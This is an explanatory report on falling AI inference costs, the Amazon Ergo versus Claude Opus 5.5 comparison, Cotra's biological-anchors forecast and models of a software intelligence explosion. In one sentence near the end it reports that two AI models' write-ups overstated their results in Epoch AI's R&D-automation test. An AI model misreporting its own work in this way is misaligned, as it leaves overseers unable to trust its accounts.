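Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of mock papers for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software. They took the cheapest seller's price for each model from Artificial Analysis' price lists for April 2024 to November 2025, recovered from the Internet Archive, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave them 138 prices for running GPQA Diamond but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified.

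For each benchmark, they fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which makes each point count for more near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how the cost changes each year for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

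That figure comes from the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table shows the yearly fall for different groups, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models | All open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
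| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | Too few models | 1.6-fold | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results as costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The SWE-bench data are so thin that they are also consistent with no fall. Costs fell more slowly across all models, perhaps because many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't test.

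Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. One suggested explanation is that strong models may have benefited more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

### From open-weight prices to better methods

The owner of a closed model can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used open-weight prices to estimate how much of the fall in price came from better methods. They divided the yearly factors of decline, 4.6 and 4.7, by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left about 3.2 and 3.3.

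The factor of 1.43 assumes that the cost of computing falls 30% a year. According to its title, the cited Epoch AI estimate is that performance per dollar improves by around 30%, which would be a factor of 1.3. The result is about 3.6 with a factor of 1.3 and 3.1 with the newer figure of 49% growth in performance per dollar, so it hardly depends on this choice.

The estimate depends much more on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. The same calculation for all open-weight models gives an annual gain of 1.9 times on AIME and 0.85 times on GPQA Diamond. Taken literally, the second number would mean that methods got worse. They also cite an energy-use experiment that showed a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that is the total over two years, the annual gain is only about 1.8-fold.

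The threefold figure measures the operations needed to use a model, though it happens to match the common estimate for training efficiency. By the square-root rule derived earlier, a threefold gain in training efficiency would reduce the size of the model needed, and so the operations needed to run it, by a factor of only about 1.73. The remaining factor of about 1.73 would have to come from other changes, such as overtraining, mixture-of-experts designs, distillation, faster serving or shorter answers. Some of these make training more expensive.

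To estimate the effect of competition, the researchers compared closed models with open-weight ones. In the table, costs for all best-value models fell 1.15 times as fast as for the open-weight ones on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on AIME. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. But prices dropped suddenly for closed models with middling GPQA scores and not for open-weight models, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

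### The 900-fold estimate

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They fitted lines through the prices of the cheapest models to reach a given score, as Scher did with training compute. GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond for $0.12. The fitted price for GPT-4's score falls 40-fold a year.

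The fastest fall was for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, and the line for it connects only four models.

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 60-fold in seven months, and the fitted line gives a rate of roughly 900-fold a year. Without Phi 4, the first and last prices would imply a fall of about 29-fold a year. The study used 36 different prices in total, and Cottier and colleagues accepted a trend if it had at least four prices.

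Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower rates: they counted the tokens each model used, studied a different period and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason matters most for reasoning models, which may have a low price per token but write very long answers. Cottier and colleagues excluded those models. For six trends among the remaining models, they found that the cost of running the benchmark fell at a similar rate to the price per token. The two measures differed most on a trend where one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold.

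The difference in period is a less convincing explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices fell unusually fast when the technology was new, but when Cottier and colleagues removed models from before January 2024, their median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Both could be right only if the decline slowed again during 2025.

The choice of scores probably matters too. Cottier and colleagues tracked scores that had set a record when a model first reached them, while the main regression in *The Price of Progress* averages over strong and weak models. For the highest scores, *The Price of Progress* finds a 31-fold fall, fairly close to the median of 50 that Cottier and colleagues found. Epoch AI now says the Cottier study isn't ideal evidence, partly because it excluded reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to models tuned for the benchmarks.

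### Three price trends in one market

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied what customers bought between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. They calculated three trends in the price per token:

| Price | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for quality | −71% |
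| Average paid | −17% |
| List prices of models already on sale | −14%, or about +11% weighted by use |

The quality adjustment estimated how much of a model's price reflected its capability, speed, the length of text it could handle, whether it was a reasoning model and whether its weights were open. It then tracked the weekly change in price with those features held constant. A fall of 71% a year is about 3.4-fold, close to the 3.8-fold fall for all models on GPQA Diamond.

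An invented example shows how the trends can differ so much. Suppose every customer uses a model that costs $10 per million tokens. A year later, a new model of the same quality costs $2.90, and a better one costs $11. The old model still costs $10, but nobody buys it. If customers buy a third of their tokens from the cheaper model and two thirds from the better one, they pay an average of $8.30 per million. The price of constant quality has fallen 71% and the average price paid has fallen 17%, while the old model's price hasn't changed.

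On OpenRouter, too, list prices rarely changed (in only 3.5% of weekly observations), and most of the fall in the quality-adjusted price came from new models. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, ended their low launch prices.

Customers took only a small part of the gain as savings. Each year, the quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of 3.4 and the average price fell by a factor of 1.2, so the remaining factor of about 2.9 went into better models. Customers mostly chose the performance effect, as developers do in Amodei's account of training costs.

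OpenRouter's customers are mainly application developers who can switch models easily, and Zhang and colleagues have no data on large companies' private contracts. Their quality-adjusted price also does not account for changes in how many tokens a model needs for a task.

Users switch models so often that a typical frontier model lost half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. But the market grew so fast that the median frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. If the market grew more slowly, developers would have much less time to earn back the extra cost of overtraining a model.

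### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

Customers give something up for the lower price of Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* by the software developer Adam Bien.

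In a test that Amazon (2026) built from its own software work, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks for an average of $1.41 per task, while Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that Ergo cost a tenth as much, so Opus must have cost about $14 per task. List prices alone would make Ergo only four to seven times cheaper, so Opus probably used more tokens as well.

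Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives about $2.20 per solved task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus, which cuts Ergo's cost advantage from tenfold to just under eightfold. The Rundown AI advises customers to count retries and human review too. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves about $1,270 but leaves 20 more failures. If an engineer has to find and fix those failures, Ergo is cheaper only when the work costs less than about $64 per failure.

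A company with reliable automatic checks could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. That would cost about $6.30 per task, less than half as much as using Opus for everything, and should solve at least as many tasks.

Amazon's results on other tests show that the difference in quality varies a lot. Opus 4.8 is Anthropic's previous generation.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
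| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 40.8 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 9.0 |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but scores only about a third as high on Amazon's longest tasks. It beats Opus 4.8 on all five tests, so someone who was satisfied with the previous generation would give up little. Amazon kept the data for its own tasks out of Ergo's training, but it chose those tasks from its own businesses.

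Bien found a smaller saving when he had each model summarise a podcast transcript and find links for it. The task cost $0.21 to $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus 5.5. Ergo wrote 23% more tokens than Opus and returned 20 checked links, compared with 32 from Opus. He ran each model only once, but the result shows that the cheaper model doesn't always use fewer tokens.

Ergo's price is weak evidence of what it cost to train. Fried points out that Amazon makes its own chips and can give the model away while still making money by running it for customers.

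### The rising cost of running the best model

A customer who always wants the highest score pays more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer frontier models were often larger and reasoned for longer, which outweighed the fall in the price per token. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

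Part of the progress in benchmark scores therefore reflects higher spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast logit(score) rose among best-value models, first ignoring cost and then holding it constant. On GPQA Diamond, it rose by 1.30 a year without the cost adjustment and 0.68 with it. A model scoring 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress was thus associated with higher spending.

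The effect was smaller on the other benchmarks. Holding cost constant reduced the yearly rise from 2.60 to 2.20 on AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on these tests, and that it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

These comparisons can't prove that the extra spending caused the improvement, because models that reason for longer also tend to have newer training. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven is too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time.

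More expensive answers may also raise training costs, because longer attempts make every round of reinforcement learning more expensive. They also make the trained model more expensive to test.

### How long a new capability stays expensive

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning will leave users with lasting costs because it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each long answer is a new cost. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

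Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities often start out expensive but doubts that they stay that way. Ord's analysis of running costs included only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how quickly cheaper models caught up. His estimate for reinforcement learning relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis, and training methods have probably improved since then.

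In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI's rough overall estimate is that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same range as in *The Price of Progress*. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower rate. A user who can afford only a tenth of the initial price would have to wait 12 to 17 months.

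Epoch AI's argument answers Ord for users who need a fixed capability and can wait. It doesn't apply to those who need the best model available, since next year's best model will probably cost even more to run. The price of a fixed capability could also start to fall more slowly, because there may be a minimum size below which a model can't work well as a general agent. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle than larger ones and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so real work may not get cheaper as quickly as these figures suggest.

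## Forecasts built on these trends

Forecasters multiply the yearly gains in hardware, training efficiency and spending to estimate when somebody will be able to afford a model that nobody can train today. Small errors in a yearly rate compound, so the estimate can be off by decades. The best-known forecast of this kind came close on hardware and spending but seems to have badly underestimated how fast training efficiency would improve.

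### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then when anyone could afford that much.

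Since no such model existed, she used the human brain as a guide. Her main estimates assume a model that does about 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times her central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Its training compute is

F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of lessons that a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience per lesson. H can be about a second for a model that predicts text, because it gets feedback on every word, but might be months for a model that plans research projects and has to wait to learn whether a plan worked. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

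She combined three versions of this estimate with three cruder ones. The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of her work.

| Anchor | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
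| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

To get from compute to dates, Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, with limits on both. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. With 2.5 years as the halving time for methods, effective compute after 2025 grows by

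1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 times a year

The full calculation gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

### The record so far

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with Epoch AI's measurements of the years since. Cotra was close on spending and hardware but did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in training efficiency, which she expected to grow 30% a year. The measured growth was 200%, a tripling each year.

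By this account, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year (3.6-fold from physical compute and 3.0-fold from efficiency), rather than the forecast 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, underestimated efficiency gains explain about three quarters of the forecast's shortfall.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects the forecast date. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times as large.

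| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10^11-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5 | 28 | 2048 |
| The same, with efficiency tripling each year | 5.6 | 15 | 2035 |
| Rates in the retrospective | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

This calculation leaves out the limits on each trend, the early rise in spending and the other anchors. It also shows why the choice of anchor matters less than one might expect. A 1,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by 7.5 years at Cotra's growth rate, but by less than three years at the faster rate.

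Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody had built, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Keeping the 16-month figure would have given a 1.7-fold improvement a year, still far below threefold. Astral Codex Ten attributes the shortfall to the choice of task, since AlexNet's performance was easy to match by then and efficiency seems to improve faster on hard tasks.

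But the threefold estimate is disputed. Cotra was only a little low if the true rate is closer to the 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold found by retraining small models, but further off than Alexander's retrospective suggests if it is nearer to Anson Ho's guess of tenfold. Transformative AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he judged her median date against the dates that forecasters now expect, from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

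The figure for physical compute is better supported. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied a 2.6-fold yearly rise in spending by a 1.35-fold rise in computation per dollar and got 3.5, nearly the same as the 3.6 above. In newer data, frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which would bring the dates forward a little more.

Other forecasters underestimated progress even more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with strong forecasting records predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Using their median answers in the model moves its date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

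Cotra's model also used a single value for each yearly rate. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher quoted in the retrospective, argued that this made the model overconfident and that the rates should have been probability distributions that change over time. A formal test of each rate's influence might then have shown how much the forecast depended on efficiency, which Cotra had studied least.

Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, and John Crox later put Epoch AI's measurements into it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast moved from about 2040 to 2030. Faster growth in compute and efficiency brought the date forward to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

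### From $1 billion to $250,000

The same arithmetic gives the future price of things AI can already do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running models about threefold. Together these make a 4.5-fold yearly improvement, which the report rounds down to "at least" four. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

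The rounding alone matters. At 4.5-fold, the six-year figure is $120,000. The next table recalculates the projection for slower and faster declines.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $16 million | $3.9 million | $980,000 |
| 4-fold | $240,000 | $15,000 | $950 |
| 10-fold | $1,000 | $10 | $0.10 |

After six years, the slow and fast cases differ by a factor of more than 15,000, and both are plausible. *The Price of Progress* estimates the threefold efficiency gain for the best-value open-weight models. The lower figures for all open-weight models, combined with better hardware, imply that costs fall only 1.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year. At the high end, Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the price of reaching fixed benchmark scores fell 13-fold a year on average. Prices also reflect competition between sellers,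 so computing costs have probably fallen more slowly than prices. Not everyone benefits from the hardware gain, since rents for older chips rose during 2026.

Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to turn the cognitive work that AI can do today into a commodity. Their examples include AI runs that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them, and one that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They imagine anyone being able to repeat such work for a few dollars. If costs fall fourfold each year, a run that costs $10,000 now would cost that little in about six years.

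They think this would happen to some degree even if the trends lasted only five more years and frontier models stopped improving. After five years, the $1 billion workload would cost about $1 million. But they also give reasons why bills might not fall. Useful work may come to need larger models. In cyber-defence, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it. Developers may also spend much of the new computing capacity on research instead of serving users.

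### Tadepalli's two conditions

If AI does part of the work of improving AI, efficiency could improve at an increasing rate. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, studied when this would become a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the amount of computing hardware and number of human researchers stay fixed.

Earlier models of the question add up all research labour, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks that all need doing. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can do, including any improvement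 in quality. Multiplying efficiency by the available compute gives X, AI labour measured in equivalent human researchers.

With L human researchers, total research output can't exceed either of two limits:

L + X

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how much extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is zero, the extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

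Efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If a company has 1,000 researchers and AI can do half of their tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise output to no more than that of about 5,900 researchers, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI can instead do 99% of the tasks, but the company's chips supply AI labour worth only 500 researchers, output is at most that of 1,500 researchers, because the same small amount of AI labour is just spread over more tasks.

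New ideas also get harder to find. Progress can keep accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles both the AI labour supply and the second limit. Tadepalli calls the number of times each one doubles per doubling of effort its "returns", so both returns must exceed 1.

He estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale. He puts the first at about 2.5-fold a year, from a weighted average of four published estimates, and the second at about 2.4-fold:

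ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07 (with unrounded inputs)

The result is barely above the threshold. Substituting other rates from the literature, with the same growth in staff, changes the verdict.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's experiments on data and training recipes | 0.5 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's average | 1.07 |
| 3.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' open-weight prices | 1.4 |
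| 10-fold | Anson Ho's guess | 2.7 |

The lowest and highest rates are for training efficiency, but Tadepalli's model depends on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. The comparison is therefore only rough.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks that each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that AI can't yet do. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that he attributes to better software, because training compute would stop growing in his scenario. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

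Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, and the reverse happened in 7%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old to support such an estimate.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

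Even this may understate how much efficiency matters. Tadepalli's range runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, which excludes Ho's best guess. He set its width by averaging the four sources' error margins, and didn't widen it to reflect the differences between their central estimates. One of the four sources includes only the gains that didn't depend on scale, about 9% a year. Leaving it out raises the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

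### Efficiency gains with compute held fixed

Past efficiency gains happened while training budgets were growing quickly, so they may be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve without new chips. Part of Tadepalli's own efficiency estimate has this problem, because it gives half its weight to the falling prices of open-weight models. Developers made those models cheap to run partly by overtraining them. He cites an estimate that overtraining a model enough to cut the compute needed to run it by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the extra compute away from its AI researchers.

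Many studies of an intelligence explosion assumed that training efficiency triples each year. In his February review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that it instead rises tenfold, which would make an explosion look much more likely. But he adds that if a large part of the measured gain came from scale-dependent improvements, then growing budgets produced progress that those studies credited to researchers. In that case, the returns to research are lower than the studies assumed, and an explosion would look less likely.

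Researchers also need compute to find out what works. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale" and then fail in larger runs. Ho adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it then.

It is unclear whether AI labour could make up for a lack of experiments, and the evidence depends on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labour and compute replace each other in AI research, where zero means not at all and values above 1 mean fairly easily. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute and about zero when they counted the compute needed for experiments at frontier scale.

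Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his main model, though the top of his range for research inputs allows for it. If research effort grows at that top rate, about 3.2-fold a year, his efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8, and the efficiency condition no longer holds at his central estimate.

However, Ho allows that researchers might find methods that work unusually well at large scale, or many small improvements that work at any scale. He suspects both are hard to find, since people have been looking for years. Better data may be a more promising route. AI systems could perhaps build better practice environments for reinforcement learning without much larger training runs, although nobody knows how much that would help.

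The NanoGPT speedrun is a small precedent for gains on fixed hardware. Training time kept falling, but METR estimated that the labour needed for each 1% improvement rose more than tenfold. AI could make that labour cheaper, but it wouldn't remove the need to run each experiment, which costs far more for a frontier model than for one that trains in 90 seconds.

Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but he still sees about a 15% chance that training efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

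### Evidence from 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

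A steady index doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, which may have helped keep progress from slowing if ideas are getting harder to find. The index also combines the effects of compute and better methods, so it can't show how fast efficiency improved. The company's position has become less clear since then. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

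Epoch AI examined four public measures and found strong evidence in three that progress had sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Reasoning models arrived together with more reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the faster trend is weak evidence of how much AI contributed to the research.

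Epoch AI tested that contribution more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen that method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

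Epoch AI's finding fits METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents improved the record by about 1.5% at most, largely by adjusting settings. But Epoch AI tested only one method, and developers have since released stronger models. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.
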